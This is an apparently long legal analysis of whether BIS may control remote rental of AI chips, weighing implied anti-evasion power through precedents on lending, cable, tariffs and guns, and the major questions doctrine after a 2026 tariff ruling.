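Until Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act, BIS has two ways to defend a rule on rented chips. It can argue that a rental is an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. Or it can argue that when Congress let BIS control those activities, it also gave BIS an unstated power to stop people from evading the controls. Lawyers call such a power implied or incidental.

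Courts have ruled on similar arguments about consumer loans, cable television, steel nails and guns. The government has won some of these cases and lost others, and differences in the wording of the statutes explain most of the results.

### Interest hidden in the price

In 1969 a door-to-door salesman sold five years of magazines to a 73-year-old widow in Florida. She paid $3.95 and agreed to pay the same amount every month for 30 months. The contract did not state the total price of $122.45. When she stopped paying, the company threatened to sue, but she sued first, under the Truth in Lending Act of 1968. The act required sellers who regularly gave credit to disclose its terms to any customer "upon whom a finance charge is or may be imposed". The company's contract mentioned no finance charge.

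A seller can easily hide a finance charge in the price. In *Mourning v. Family Publications Service, Inc.* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of two merchants who each sell a $40 watch for a dollar a week over 52 weeks. One describes the deal as $40 for the watch and $12 for credit, and the other as a $52 watch with free credit. The customers pay the same, but only the first merchant admits to a finance charge. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the regulations under the Truth in Lending Act, therefore required disclosure whenever a customer could pay in more than four installments, with or without a finance charge.

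The Board was therefore regulating some sales that Congress had not mentioned. The Court upheld the rule because Congress had told the Board to write regulations that "in the judgment of the Board" were necessary or proper to carry out the act's purposes or "to prevent circumvention or evasion thereof". Witnesses at congressional hearings had also warned repeatedly that merchants would hide interest in the price. The Court split five to four on the outcome, but three of the dissenters agreed that the rule was valid and the fourth did not reach the question.

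The magazine company also objected that the rule covered merchants who really charged nothing for credit. The Court agreed that it did, but held that an agency's rule may cover a reasonable margin of innocent conduct to make enforcement effective. It noted that disclosure was not a severe burden.

An agency with power to prevent evasion can sometimes do much more than require disclosure. *Mourning* relied on *Gemsco v. Walling* (1945), a case about minimum wage orders. Employers could escape these orders by having employees work at home, where nobody could check their hours, so the official in charge banned homework for the companies concerned. The wage statute did not specifically mention homework, but it required him to include terms necessary "to prevent the circumvention or evasion" of his orders. The Court upheld the ban as the only effective measure.

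ECRA's grant of rule-making power does not mention evasion, although the statute makes acts intended to evade it an offense. In this respect it resembles the statute in *American Trucking Associations v. United States* (1953), whose general rule-making clause did not mention evasion either. Trucking companies licensed by the Interstate Commerce Commission were hiring trucks and drivers from unlicensed owners, often for a single trip, and the agency found that this undermined its regulation of the industry. It required most such leases to last at least 30 days. Congress had not mentioned leasing, but the Supreme Court upheld the rules because the practice could directly frustrate the regulation that Congress had ordered. The rules applied to licensed truckers, whom Congress had plainly put under the agency's control, so the Court did not have to decide whether the agency could have regulated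 anyone else.

### Cable television and the limits of ancillary power

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulated cable television companies, although they were outside the groups named in the Communications Act of 1934. The Act had detailed provisions for broadcasters and for telephone companies and other common carriers, which must carry anyone's messages. Early cable companies were neither broadcasters nor common carriers. They picked up broadcasters' signals with a large antenna and sent them by wire to paying customers.

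In 1959 the FCC said cable fell into neither of its main regulatory categories, declined to regulate it, and asked Congress for legislation. The Senate debated a bill and sent it back to committee. By late 1965 there were 1,847 cable systems, many carrying stations from distant cities, and the FCC had decided it could regulate them. A San Diego television station then complained that cable companies were splitting its audience by importing stations from Los Angeles. The FCC ordered the companies not to expand into new areas until it held hearings.

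In *United States v. Southwestern Cable Co.* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the FCC's authority to regulate cable television. The Communications Act applied to "all interstate and foreign communication by wire or radio", which included cable. Within that field, the FCC could take measures "reasonably ancillary to the effective performance" of its duties for television broadcasting. Congress had made the FCC responsible for distributing broadcasting fairly among communities, and the FCC had reasonably found that unregulated cable might drive local stations out of business.

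The cable companies competed with broadcasters, which the FCC regulated, and the FCC feared that this competition would defeat its plans for broadcasting. Nobody accused the companies of evasion. The reasoning still helps an agency that wants to stop evasion, because an activity that people use to escape a rule threatens the rule more directly than competition does. But the Court limited the power to what the FCC needed to regulate broadcasting and expressed no view on whether the FCC could regulate cable for any other reason.

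The cable companies also relied on the FCC's failed requests for legislation. The Court gave these requests little weight, saying that an agency unsure of its powers should be encouraged to ask Congress for clarification and that the FCC might have wanted more detailed guidance. BIS can use this reasoning to answer critics who treat its support for the Remote Access Security Act as an admission that it lacks authority. *Southwestern Cable* is closer to BIS's situation than the pension case, which BIS can also cite, because the FCC, like BIS, first declined to regulate and then changed its mind.

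An agency's ancillary power cannot override a limit that Congress wrote. The FCC later required cable operators to open channels to outside users, which treated the operators much like common carriers such as telephone companies. The Communications Act says that a person engaged in broadcasting shall not "be deemed a common carrier", and in 1979 the U.S. Supreme Court held in *FCC v. Midwest Video* that the rules were not reasonably ancillary to the regulation of broadcasting.

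The FCC's next large claim of authority was over the design of television sets. Digital broadcasts are easy to copy and send over the internet, and the FCC feared that studios would keep their best programs off the air. In 2003 it adopted rules about the "broadcast flag", a code in the signal that marks a program as not to be redistributed. The rules would have required manufacturers to build receivers that recognized and obeyed the flag.

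In *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many cases about agencies, struck down the rules. The FCC had cited no specific provision of the act and relied only on its ancillary power. It argued that Congress had defined communication to include "apparatus" used in receiving a transmission. But the flag took effect only after the broadcast was over. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court said Congress had never given the FCC authority over "consumers' use of television receiver apparatus after the completion of broadcast transmissions".

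The FCC failed the first step of *Southwestern Cable*, so the court did not need to ask how much the flag would help broadcasting. The court also rejected the FCC's argument that no statute forbade the rules, because an agency needs a grant of power to act. Congress had also passed narrow laws about receivers, such as a 1962 act requiring sets to pick up all television channels, which would have been unnecessary if the FCC already had general power over receiver design.

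The broadcast flag decision is the best precedent against a BIS order requiring manufacturers to build location reporting into chips that need no export license. But the FCC had power over communications and tried to regulate the equipment that receives them, whereas BIS has power over the chip itself. A challenger would have to argue that BIS's power covers where a chip goes but not how its maker designs it.

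### Tariffs on nails

President Trump put a 25 percent tariff on imported steel in March 2018 under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which requires the President to respond when the Commerce Secretary finds that imports of an article threaten national security. The tariff was meant to keep American steel mills running at 80 percent of capacity. But it covered products such as bars and sheets, not things made from them. Foreign mills could sell steel to foreign nail makers, who then exported the nails to the United States without paying the new tariff. In January 2020 Trump extended the tariff to nails, tacks, staples and some other products, describing this as a response to circumvention.

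Importers of nails sued, and the trade court ruled for them. The Federal Circuit reversed in *PrimeSource Building Products, Inc. v. United States* (2023) and upheld the extension. The court wrote approvingly of the President "acting to close a loophole", a phrase that defenders of other rules against evasion will probably quote. Thompson Hine's *U.S. Supreme Court Declines to Hear Section 232 Steel Appeal* (2023) reports that the Supreme Court turned down the importers' petition that October, which ended the case without endorsing the Federal Circuit's decision.

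The government did not need an implied power in that case, because section 232 lets the President adjust imports of "the article and its derivatives", and nails are derivatives of steel. The importers argued that the tariff on nails came too late. The statute gives the President 90 days after the Secretary's report to decide on action and 15 more days to carry it out, and Trump had extended the tariff to nails almost two years after the report. The court held that he had announced a continuing plan within the deadline and could adjust it later to reach the same goal, at least while the original finding was not stale.

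The case supports an agency that closes a gap by using a power Congress gave it, even if it does so later than people expected, but it gives little help to an agency that needs a new power. Judges also review a President's section 232 decisions more leniently than most agency rules. The Federal Circuit said it would step in only for a clear misreading of the statute, a significant procedural violation or action outside the delegated power, and it did not re-examine the President's factual findings.

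### Two rules about guns

In two recent cases, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) tried to apply an old definition to a product that functioned like a regulated one. It lost the first and won the second.

Federal law defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires "automatically more than one shot" by "a single function of the trigger". A bump stock replaces the rear part of a semiautomatic rifle. When the shooter keeps pushing the gun forward, its recoil makes the trigger strike the shooter's finger repeatedly, so the rifle fires almost as fast as a machine gun. ATF had said more than ten times that bump stocks were lawful. After a gunman used them to kill 58 people in Las Vegas in 2017, ATF issued a rule that classified them as machine guns and ordered owners to destroy or surrender them.

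The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the rule by six votes to three in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024). The majority found that the trigger resets before every shot, so each shot is a separate "function of the trigger". It also found that the gun does not fire "automatically" if the shooter has to keep pushing it forward.

ATF argued that this reading let people evade the machine gun ban with a cheap accessory, and it invoked an old presumption against reading a statute in a way that makes it useless. The majority replied that a law is not useless just because it draws a narrower line than its purpose might suggest, and that the ban still covered all traditional machine guns. It added that ATF could hardly call this reading unworkable after following it for almost a decade. Justice Alito, who joined the majority, thought the Congress that wrote the definition would have seen no material difference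 between a machine gun and a rifle with the accessory. But he thought the words were clear and Congress would have to amend them.

Any agency that closes a gap in a statutory definition has to deal with Garland v. Cargill. The bump stock rule addressed a real danger and the evasion was obvious, but the agency lost because Congress had defined machineguns by their mechanism. The three dissenters also started from the text, but they read "a single function of the trigger" as one pull by the shooter, which a bump stock turns into continuous fire.

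The second case concerned "ghost guns", which people assemble at home from kits. Sellers said the kits were not firearms, so they did not need to put serial numbers on the parts or check buyers' backgrounds. Police forces sent about 1,600 of these guns to the federal government for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. In 2022 ATF extended the rules for firearms to kits that a buyer can readily turn into a working gun, and to some unfinished frames and receivers, the parts that hold a gun's firing mechanism.

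ATF won *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) in the U.S. Supreme Court by seven votes to two. Congress had defined a firearm to include a weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire. One kit contained every part of a pistol, and a buyer could assemble it in about 20 minutes with common tools. The Court held that this kit was a weapon and met the definition. It noted that Congress had expressly included starter guns, which also need some work before they can fire a bullet.

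The plaintiffs had brought what the lower courts called a facial challenge, an attack on the whole rule before ATF had applied it to anyone. They did not dispute that they therefore had to show that the rule conflicted with the statute on its face, and they lost because some kits clearly met the definition. The Court left open whether ATF could regulate kits that take much more work to finish.

ATF had also changed its rules in this second case, but the new rule extended its decades-old practice of regulating some unfinished frames and receivers, while the bump stock rule reversed an existing practice. The wording of the two definitions mattered more, because "may readily be converted" can cover a product that is almost a gun, while "a single function of the trigger" excludes a gun that is almost automatic.

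Courts may read a statute more narrowly when it carries criminal penalties. Judges traditionally read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favor, and in *FCC v. American Broadcasting Co.* (1954) the Supreme Court refused to let the FCC read a criminal ban on broadcast lotteries more broadly than a criminal court would. The appeals court in the bump stock case relied partly on the same principle. But in *Mourning* the Supreme Court refused to extend it to every regulation issued under a statute that contains criminal penalties. The Court said the principle is meant to ensure fair warning, which an explicit rule provides.

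### How much the word "necessary" adds

Many statutes let an agency make the rules "necessary" to carry them out, as ECRA does in its catch-all, section 4813(a)(16). In *Mourning*, the U.S. Supreme Court read such clauses broadly, writing that even where Congress says nothing about evasion, a regulation is valid if it is "reasonably related to the purposes of the enabling legislation". The Court took the phrase from *Thorpe v. Housing Authority of Durham* (1969), which upheld a federal requirement that public housing authorities tell tenants why they were being evicted.

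Later courts have not read that sentence literally. A literal reading would let an agency do almost anything useful, because Congress usually states a statute's purposes in broad terms. *Ragsdale v. Wolverine World Wide* (2002) concerned a Labor Department rule on the 12 weeks of unpaid leave that federal law guarantees to many workers. Under the rule, an employer that failed to tell a worker that an absence counted as this leave could owe the worker 12 more weeks, even if the mistake had done the worker no harm. The government relied on *Mourning*, but the Supreme Court struck down the rule, five to four, because the leave statute made employers liable only for harm they caused. The department had power to make rules necessary to carry out the statute, but it could not use that power to change the statute's remedies.

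In *Merck v. HHS* (2020), the D.C. Circuit considered how far such a clause reaches when there is no direct conflict. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which runs the public insurance programs Medicare and Medicaid, required drug companies to state list prices in television advertisements for drugs costing $35 or more a month. HHS hoped to lower prices and save the programs money. It relied on clauses allowing rules necessary to administer Medicare and rules "necessary to the efficient administration" of its functions.

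The court struck down the rule. It held that a rule under these clauses needed a real and visible connection to running the two programs, and that this connection was too weak. HHS was regulating what private companies told the public, including people in neither program. The list price was also often far from what Medicare, Medicaid or their patients would pay. The court saw almost no limit to the health care rules HHS could make under its theory, since almost everything in that market affects the programs' costs.

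*Merck* matters because the court examined how closely the rule was tied to a job that Congress had given the department, and did not accept a general benefit to the programs' finances as enough. The case does not directly address loopholes, since the drug companies were not evading anything. It also depended partly on the word "administration", which is narrower than a power to "carry out" a whole statute.

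The scope of a "necessary" clause depends heavily on the words around it. In the lending statute, Congress left the judgment of necessity to the Federal Reserve Board. In other statutes, including ECRA, it requires only that rules be necessary, which makes it easier for a court to decide for itself whether they are. The word itself also limits agencies to some extent. In *AT&T v. Iowa Utilities Board* (1999), the Supreme Court faulted the FCC for treating access to a rival's telephone network as "necessary" whenever lacking it would raise a competitor's costs at all. An agency does not have to show that no other measure could work, but it must show that its measure is more than convenient.

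### A test for implied power

The results fit a short test, though none of the opinions states it in full. An agency may forbid a way around its statute if two conditions hold:

1. The rule does not contradict a limit that Congress wrote into the text.
2. Either Congress told the agency to prevent evasion and the rule is reasonably related to that aim, or the rule regulates something within the statute's subject and the agency's stated power would largely fail without it.

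Four facts about each case therefore matter most:

| Decision | Did Congress mention evasion? | What the rule regulated | Link to a stated power | Conflict with the text? | Government won? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mourning* | Yes | Installment sales, some without a finance charge | Close | No | Yes |
| *Southwestern Cable* | No | Cable systems, which are communication by wire | Close | No | Yes |
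| *PrimeSource* | No, but it named derivatives | Steel derivatives | Close | No | Yes |
| *VanDerStok* | No, but it covered convertible weapons | Gun kits, some of which are weapons | Close | No | Yes |
| *American Library Association* | No | Receivers after the broadcast had ended | Not decided | Outside the act's subject | No |
| *Merck* | No | Advertising to the general public | Weak | No express conflict | No |
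| *Cargill* | No | Rifles that fire one shot per trigger function | Close in effect | Yes | No |

The table shows why "closing a loophole" is a weak argument by itself. Bump stocks defeated the purpose of the machine gun ban about as directly as imported nails defeated the purpose of the steel tariff, yet the government lost the bump stock case and won the nail case. When the government won under a statute that didn't mention evasion, it could point to other words in the statute that already covered the conduct, such as "derivatives" or "communication by wire". A practical need for the rule helps the agency only if the statute contains such words.

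A rule that conflicts with the statute's text fails, however strong the other factors are. But it is often hard to tell whether Congress set a limit or just did not think of something. The lending statute mentioned only sales with a finance charge, and the magazine company argued that this excluded all others. The Court disagreed because nothing in the act suggested that Congress had tried to list every transaction the Board could regulate. The bump stock case involved a definition, which the Court treats as nearly conclusive. An agency is therefore much more likely to win when the conduct it regulates is missing from a general description than when that conduct falls outside a defined term.

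Whether a rule regulates something the statute names or only something related to it also depends on how a lawyer describes the rule. The broadcast flag rules sound permissible when described as rules about television, but not when described as rules about what a machine does after the transmission ends. In *American Trucking*, the agency could say that it was regulating licensed truckers, though its rules also affected the owners of leased trucks. An agency improves its chances if it directs a rule at people or things that Congress put under its control, so that any effect on others is a consequence of that regulation.

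### What is left of the generous standard

*Mourning* is more than fifty years old and did not rely on *Chevron*, the 1984 decision that *Loper Bright* overruled. Its result also remains precedent on the lending statute, because *Loper Bright* left standing even the earlier rulings that relied on *Chevron*.

The two parts of *Mourning* are not equally secure. The Court first asked whether Congress had authorized any measure against hidden interest, and then whether the Board's choice was reasonably related to that aim. A judge today would answer the first question without deference to the agency. If the statute mentions evasion, the answer should be the same, because the Court in 1973 relied on the statute's words and legislative history and did not simply accept the Board's opinion.

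The second part is consistent with *Loper Bright*, which still allows Congress to delegate discretion to an agency, and "in the judgment of the Board" is a clear example of such a delegation. So almost all of *Mourning* remains good law for statutes that tell an agency to prevent evasion, including its holding that the agency's rules may cover some innocent conduct.

The standard for a bare "necessary" clause is in much more doubt. If any regulation reasonably related to a statute's purposes were valid, the agency would in effect set the limits of its own power, a job *Loper Bright* gives to judges. An agency can reply that *Loper Bright* cited, as an example of delegated discretion, a statute telling the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate power plants if it found this "appropriate and necessary." But Congress had already named power plants in that statute, so the agency could decide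 whether to regulate them without having to find a new subject.

The Supreme Court has not relied on the generous standard in its recent gun cases. ATF cited a clause allowing regulations "necessary to carry out" the gun law when it issued the ghost gun rule, but the Court decided the case on the definition of a firearm. In *Ghost guns case shows justices seriously engaging with statutory text*, a comment for a legal group that often opposes federal agencies, Boden (2025) observes that the majority and the dissent both examined the statute's words without deferring to ATF.

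A bare clause can still support some rules against evasion. *American Trucking* remains good law, so a court can accept that an agency needs such rules to make its stated powers work, such as a duty to keep records or a ban on sham transactions. The clause gives less support the further a rule goes from protecting a power the agency has toward regulating an activity that Congress did not put under its control. Judges will now decide where a particular rule falls between the two, and they will probably look at the statute's definitions before its purposes.

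## The 2026 tariff decision and the demand for clear authorization

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress, not just a plausible reading of a statute, to decide matters of vast economic or political significance. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three against the worldwide tariffs that President Trump had based on IEEPA. Only three of the six Justices in the majority relied on the doctrine. The Justices also disagreed about whether it applies to foreign affairs, which include export controls.

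### What makes a question major

The Court first named the doctrine in a majority opinion in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). Congress had told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to base emission limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". For decades the EPA had based such limits on equipment or methods that let a plant run more cleanly. In 2015 it decided that the best system was to move production from coal to gas, wind and solar power, and it set limits that existing coal plants could not meet any other way. The Court held that the EPA needed clearer authorization from Congress, even though shifting production is a "system" in the dictionary sense.

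Besides Congress's refusal to enact similar programs, the rule's importance and novelty counted against the EPA. The rule would have let the EPA decide how much of the country's electricity should come from coal, at a cost of billions of dollars. The EPA had found this power in a little-used provision of an old statute. It had also admitted that planning the electricity supply required expertise it did not traditionally need.

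The Court set no dollar threshold. Gorod, Frazelle and Rowell (2023) stress that it reserved the doctrine for "extraordinary cases", so most agency rules never raise the issue. When the doctrine applies, neither a merely possible reading of a statute nor a broad or vague phrase is enough. Congress does not have to use particular words, but it must have addressed the power specifically enough that a court need not guess.

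### The tariffs and the words of IEEPA

In February 2025 Trump imposed tariffs of 25 percent on most imports from Canada and Mexico and 10 percent on most imports from China, citing an emergency over illegal drugs. In April he declared another emergency, over trade deficits, and imposed tariffs of at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners, with higher rates for dozens of countries. He changed the rates often, and at one point the total on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. The government collected more than $200 billion, according to law professor Ronald Levin's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* in The Regulatory Review.

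IEEPA does not mention tariffs. It lets the President "regulate" the "importation" of property in which a foreigner has an interest, and the government based its claim to tariff power on those two words, which are separated by 16 others in the statute. Under the government's reading, a President who had declared an emergency could tax any product from any country, at any rate and for any length of time.

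Two toy companies sued in Washington. Five other small businesses and 12 states sued in the Court of International Trade, a specialized court in New York. The Supreme Court ordered the toy companies' suit dismissed because it belonged in the trade court, but it decided the other case on the merits. Walsh (2026), in *Supreme Court Strikes Trump Tariffs in Case Brought by Educational Toy Companies*, notes that the toy companies still got the result they wanted.

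### What six Justices agreed on

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the main opinion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026), its only binding parts are those that Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson all joined. Those parts do not use the major questions doctrine.

The six justices in the majority began with the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to tax. A tariff is a tax on imports, and the government conceded that the President has no power of his own to impose one in peacetime, so he needed a statute that authorized it.

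They then turned to the word "regulate", which ordinarily means to control something by rules and does not usually include taxing. The Securities and Exchange Commission may regulate trading in securities, for example, but the government agreed that the commission cannot tax trades. The government could not name a single statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. IEEPA also lists eight other verbs, such as "block" and "prohibit", and none of them lets the President raise revenue. The same verbs apply to exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of IEEPA unconstitutional.

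The government replied that a tariff is milder than a ban on imports, which IEEPA plainly allows, so the power to ban must include the power to tax. The Court answered that a tax differs from a ban in kind, not just in degree. BIS relies on a similar argument when it attaches conditions to chip licenses that it could have refused. The Court's reasoning does not undermine ordinary conditions, such as a promise to bar military users from using the chips, because these restrict a transaction and raise no money.

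Presidents had used IEEPA often since 1977 without ever finding a tariff power in it, and in its binding opinion the Court called this strong evidence that no such power existed. In the dispute over remote access, opponents of BIS can make the same argument about the years in which BIS told companies that its rules did not cover renting out computing power.

The other point helps BIS. In 1975 a federal appeals court upheld President Nixon's import surcharge under identical words in an older statute, the Trading with the Enemy Act. The government argued that Congress adopted this reading when it copied the words into IEEPA two years later. The Supreme Court disagreed, because one limited decision by a specialized court had not given the words a well-settled meaning. If a published appellate decision was not enough, a few advisory letters interpreting BIS's own regulations can hardly prove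 that Congress adopted BIS's old view when it passed ECRA.

### Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett

Gorsuch and Barrett also joined the parts of Roberts's opinion that applied the major questions doctrine. Roberts noted that when Congress lets the President impose tariffs, it uses words like "duty" and sets limits, such as a maximum of 15 percent for 150 days. The government predicted that the tariffs would reduce the national deficit by $4 trillion, whereas the student loan plan that the Court struck down under the doctrine in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) would have cost $430 billion. Roberts wrote that the President therefore needed clear authorization, and that the word "regulate" did not provide it.

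Roberts refused to make an exception for emergency statutes. The Court had rejected the same request in the student loan case. He also noted that dozens of IEEPA emergencies were still in force, including one from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades earlier. A President who gained new powers by declaring an emergency would have a reason to declare more emergencies.

Roberts also refused an exception for foreign affairs, but in narrower terms. He accepted that the President has some independent powers abroad and that Congress may well intend to give him flexibility in many national security matters. But he thought an exception made little sense for tariffs, because the Constitution gives Congress alone the power to impose them in peacetime. He set aside "other powers that implicate foreign affairs", so his opinion does not settle whether the doctrine applies to export controls.

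Gorsuch went further in a concurrence. He thought the doctrine might have less force where the President and Congress have overlapping powers, as they do over the armed forces. He relied on *Foreign Affairs, Nondelegation, and the Major Questions Doctrine*, by the law professors Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith, which opposes a general exception for foreign affairs but favors looser limits where the President has independent power. Gorsuch did not discuss export controls, but his test is a problem for BIS. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and he quoted a scholar who wrote that the President has no independent power to do so. BIS would have a better claim to overlapping power over chips bound for a foreign army than over chips used to train a commercial AI model.

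Gorsuch also discussed *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), which the government often cites for broad presidential power abroad. The Court upheld a law that let the President ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war. Gorsuch emphasized that Congress had decided in advance the type of goods, the two countries, and the finding about peace that the President had to make. Congress decided much less in ECRA, which covers every country and leaves the list of goods to the Secretary.

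Barrett agreed with Roberts but denied that the doctrine is a special rule. She thinks judges should read a statute as a sensible reader would, expecting Congress to make the biggest policy decisions itself. She would accept subtler signs that Congress had delegated a power, whereas she understood Gorsuch to insist that Congress speak precisely. Levin concludes that her support for the doctrine has become "nominal at best". BIS might persuade her by pointing to the overall design of ECRA, which centers on licensing sensitive technology for national security reasons, even if no single phrase names remote access.

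### Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson

Justice Kagan, joined by Sotomayor and Jackson, wrote that ordinary interpretation was enough to reject the tariffs. She multiplied IEEPA's nine verbs by its 11 objects, which include "use" and "transfer" as well as "importation", and counted 99 things that the President may do. On her reading, 98 of them restrict or control foreign transactions, as import quotas and quarantines do, and a power to tax would be the only exception.

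Kagan proposed neither a stricter nor a looser rule for national security. Gorsuch accused her of applying the major questions doctrine without admitting it, and she replied that she had read this statute the same way she had read statutes in earlier cases. Jackson added that committee reports from 1941 and 1977 show that Congress wanted the President to be able to freeze and control foreigners' property. An IEEPA ban on renting American servers to Chinese companies would be close to that purpose, though the statute's exceptions might still cause problems.

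### The dissent and foreign affairs

Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Thomas and Alito, would have upheld the tariffs. He called them a traditional way to regulate imports, "like quotas and embargoes". He accepted that the tariffs were of major significance but found the authorization clear. He also argued that the major questions doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs.

Gorsuch said this exception would cover a President who used a statute to change how allies or enemies behave, even if the measure had large effects at home. The dissent cited *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), in which the Court let the President detain enemy fighters under a law that authorized military force without mentioning detention. It also cited *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Court let President Reagan suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran after a deal to free hostages. Gorsuch answered that in both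 cases the President was also using his own powers.

Kavanaugh had set out the idea a year earlier in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission charges telecommunications companies to pay for phone and internet service in poor and rural areas, and the Court rejected a claim that Congress had given it too much power over those charges. In a concurrence that nobody joined, Kavanaugh wrote that the Court had never applied the major questions doctrine to national security or foreign policy. He thought Congress usually means to give the President "substantial authority and flexibility" in those areas and writes limits into the statute when it wants them. By February 2026, two other justices had taken the same position.

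Thomas, also writing alone, argued that Congress may not delegate its power to make rules for taking people's life, liberty or property, but may delegate its other powers, including power over foreign trade. He cited early laws that did so. A 1790 law required traders dealing with Indian tribes to get a license and follow the President's rules, and a 1794 law let the President stop ships from leaving port.

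Law professor Steve Vladeck argues in *The Gorsuch-Kagan Tariffs Exchange* that the dissent is inconsistent, because the same three Justices applied the major questions doctrine to the student loan plan, even though the statute behind that plan had as strong a claim to concern national security as the tariff statute. The Volokh Conspiracy's *How Should The Non-Delegation Doctrine and the Major Question Doctrine Apply* (2026) partly sides with the dissenters, saying that Roberts and Gorsuch did not fully answer them.

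Before the ruling, scholars disagreed about whether the major questions doctrine endangered economic sanctions. *The National Security Consequences of the Major Questions Doctrine* warns that the doctrine could undo sanctions because they rest on very broad grants of power. Ezra (2025), in *Foreign Affairs Exceptionalism in Statutory Interpretation*, thought such fears misguided because the Supreme Court in practice applies a "reverse" doctrine that favors the President in foreign affairs. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Eichensehr on the Major Questions Doctrine, Exceptions, and Foreign Affairs*, 2026), Kristen Eichensehr of Harvard Law School concludes that even after the tariff decision, it is unclear how, or whether, the Court will apply the doctrine in future foreign affairs cases.

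### Why a license is not a tariff

The tariffs failed mainly because they raised revenue, which draws on Congress's power to tax. An export license requirement restricts a transaction and raises no revenue, so it does not draw on that power. Congress also named licenses in ECRA, and IEEPA lets the President act through "instructions, licenses, or otherwise". Export licensing is not a newly discovered power, since the government has licensed exports of strategic goods almost continuously since 1940.

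A challenger would describe the new power more narrowly, as licensing the use of a computer that has already been abroad for years. Unlike export licensing, that power has very little history. The description matters because in the tariff case the government said it was regulating imports, which Presidents had done under IEEPA for decades, but the Court asked whether any President had used IEEPA to impose a tariff. BIS therefore cannot rely only on the long history of export licensing. It has to show that this history includes control over remote users, perhaps through its older restrictions on end uses and end users.

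Licenses also become hard to distinguish from taxes if the government charges for them. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed President Ford to charge license fees on imported oil, but under a trade statute that was worded more broadly than IEEPA and also mentioned duties. In 2026 the Court declined to extend that decision to IEEPA. Demanding a percentage of chip sales in return for export licenses looks much more like the tariffs than like ordinary licensing, and ECRA separately bans fees.

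### Counting votes

A challenger to an export rule could make three arguments. Besides the major questions doctrine and the ordinary meaning of the statute, the challenger could invoke the nondelegation doctrine, under which Congress may not hand over its legislative power without an "intelligible principle" to guide its use. The opinions suggest this count:

| Argument | Justices who might accept it | Main obstacle |
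|---|---|---|
| Congress had to authorize the rule clearly, and did not | Gorsuch, possibly Roberts and Barrett | Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito exempt foreign affairs. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson do not use the doctrine. |
| The statute's words, read normally, do not cover the conduct | Potentially any of the nine | The result depends on the wording of ECRA. |
| Congress delegated too much power | Probably only Gorsuch | The Court rejected this argument in *Consumers' Research*, and Thomas thinks Congress may delegate power over foreign trade. |

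Mondaq's *Major Questions, Major Drama* advises challengers to raise the major questions doctrine because a majority of the Court is still willing to use it. Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett, Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito do accept the doctrine in general, but six Justices would probably not use it against an export rule with an obvious national security purpose. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito, who dissented in the tariff case, would exempt foreign affairs, and Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson reject a special demand for clarity. A challenger who relied on the doctrine alone could therefore expect three votes at most.

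A challenge based on the statute's ordinary meaning is more promising. A challenger who convinced Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett would need two more votes, and Kagan's opinion shows that Justices who dislike the major questions doctrine can still read a broad statute narrowly. Those votes would be hard to predict. In the bump stock case, Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito held the government to a precise definition, while Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson preferred a reading based on how the device works in practice. If the Justices took the same approaches to "end user", BIS could win the votes of Justices who ruled against Trump's tariffs and lose some of those who supported them.

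### Lower courts since February

Most of the early litigation concerned refunds. EY's *U.S. Court of International Trade orders liquidation and reliquidation of certain entries* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the trade court held that every importer who had paid the unlawful tariffs was entitled to the benefit of the decision. The government's appeal of a similar order was still pending in August. Law360's *Temporary Tariffs Exceeded Trump's Power, Fed. Circ. Told* reports that the trade court also ruled against temporary tariffs that Trump had based on a law about balance-of-payments deficits. That dispute, which went to the Federal Circuit, has little bearing on export controls because it concerns the conditions of a statute that expressly allows import surcharges.

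The most useful ruling for BIS is the U.S. Court of International Trade's decision of 13 August 2026 in *Axle of Dearborn, Inc. v. Dep't of Com*. Detroit Axle, a car parts seller, brought Chinese parts to a warehouse in Mexico and shipped them to American customers in packages worth less than $800, which entered duty-free. In 2025, Trump used IEEPA to end that exemption. After the Supreme Court's decision, the company argued that removing an exemption from tariffs is the same as imposing a tariff.

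All three judges disagreed. IEEPA lets the President "nullify" or "void" the exercise of any "privilege" with respect to foreign property, and Congress had twice used the word "privilege" for this exemption in the customs statute. Ending the exemption created no new tax, because it subjected small packages to the same duties that already applied to larger ones. The President could not use this power to escape the 15 percent cap in another tariff law, for example, because that cap restricts the President and is not a privilege for importers.

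The company also argued that "privilege" meant only traditional property rights, such as an owner's right to control goods. The judges refused to add a limit that Congress had not written. They did not discuss the major questions doctrine, although the measure affected low-value imports from every country. Axios' *Trump wins legal battle to keep cheap imports subject to tariffs* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court had not addressed the exemption.

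Other courts do not have to follow this trial court decision, and no court appears to have applied the tariff ruling to an export control by early December 2026. But the judges' method suits a dispute over chip rentals. They looked for a specific word that covered the President's action, then checked that their reading left the power with limits. Under ECRA, BIS would have to point such a court to the words "in-country transfer" and explain the limits of its reading.

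## The November 2026 rule on remote access

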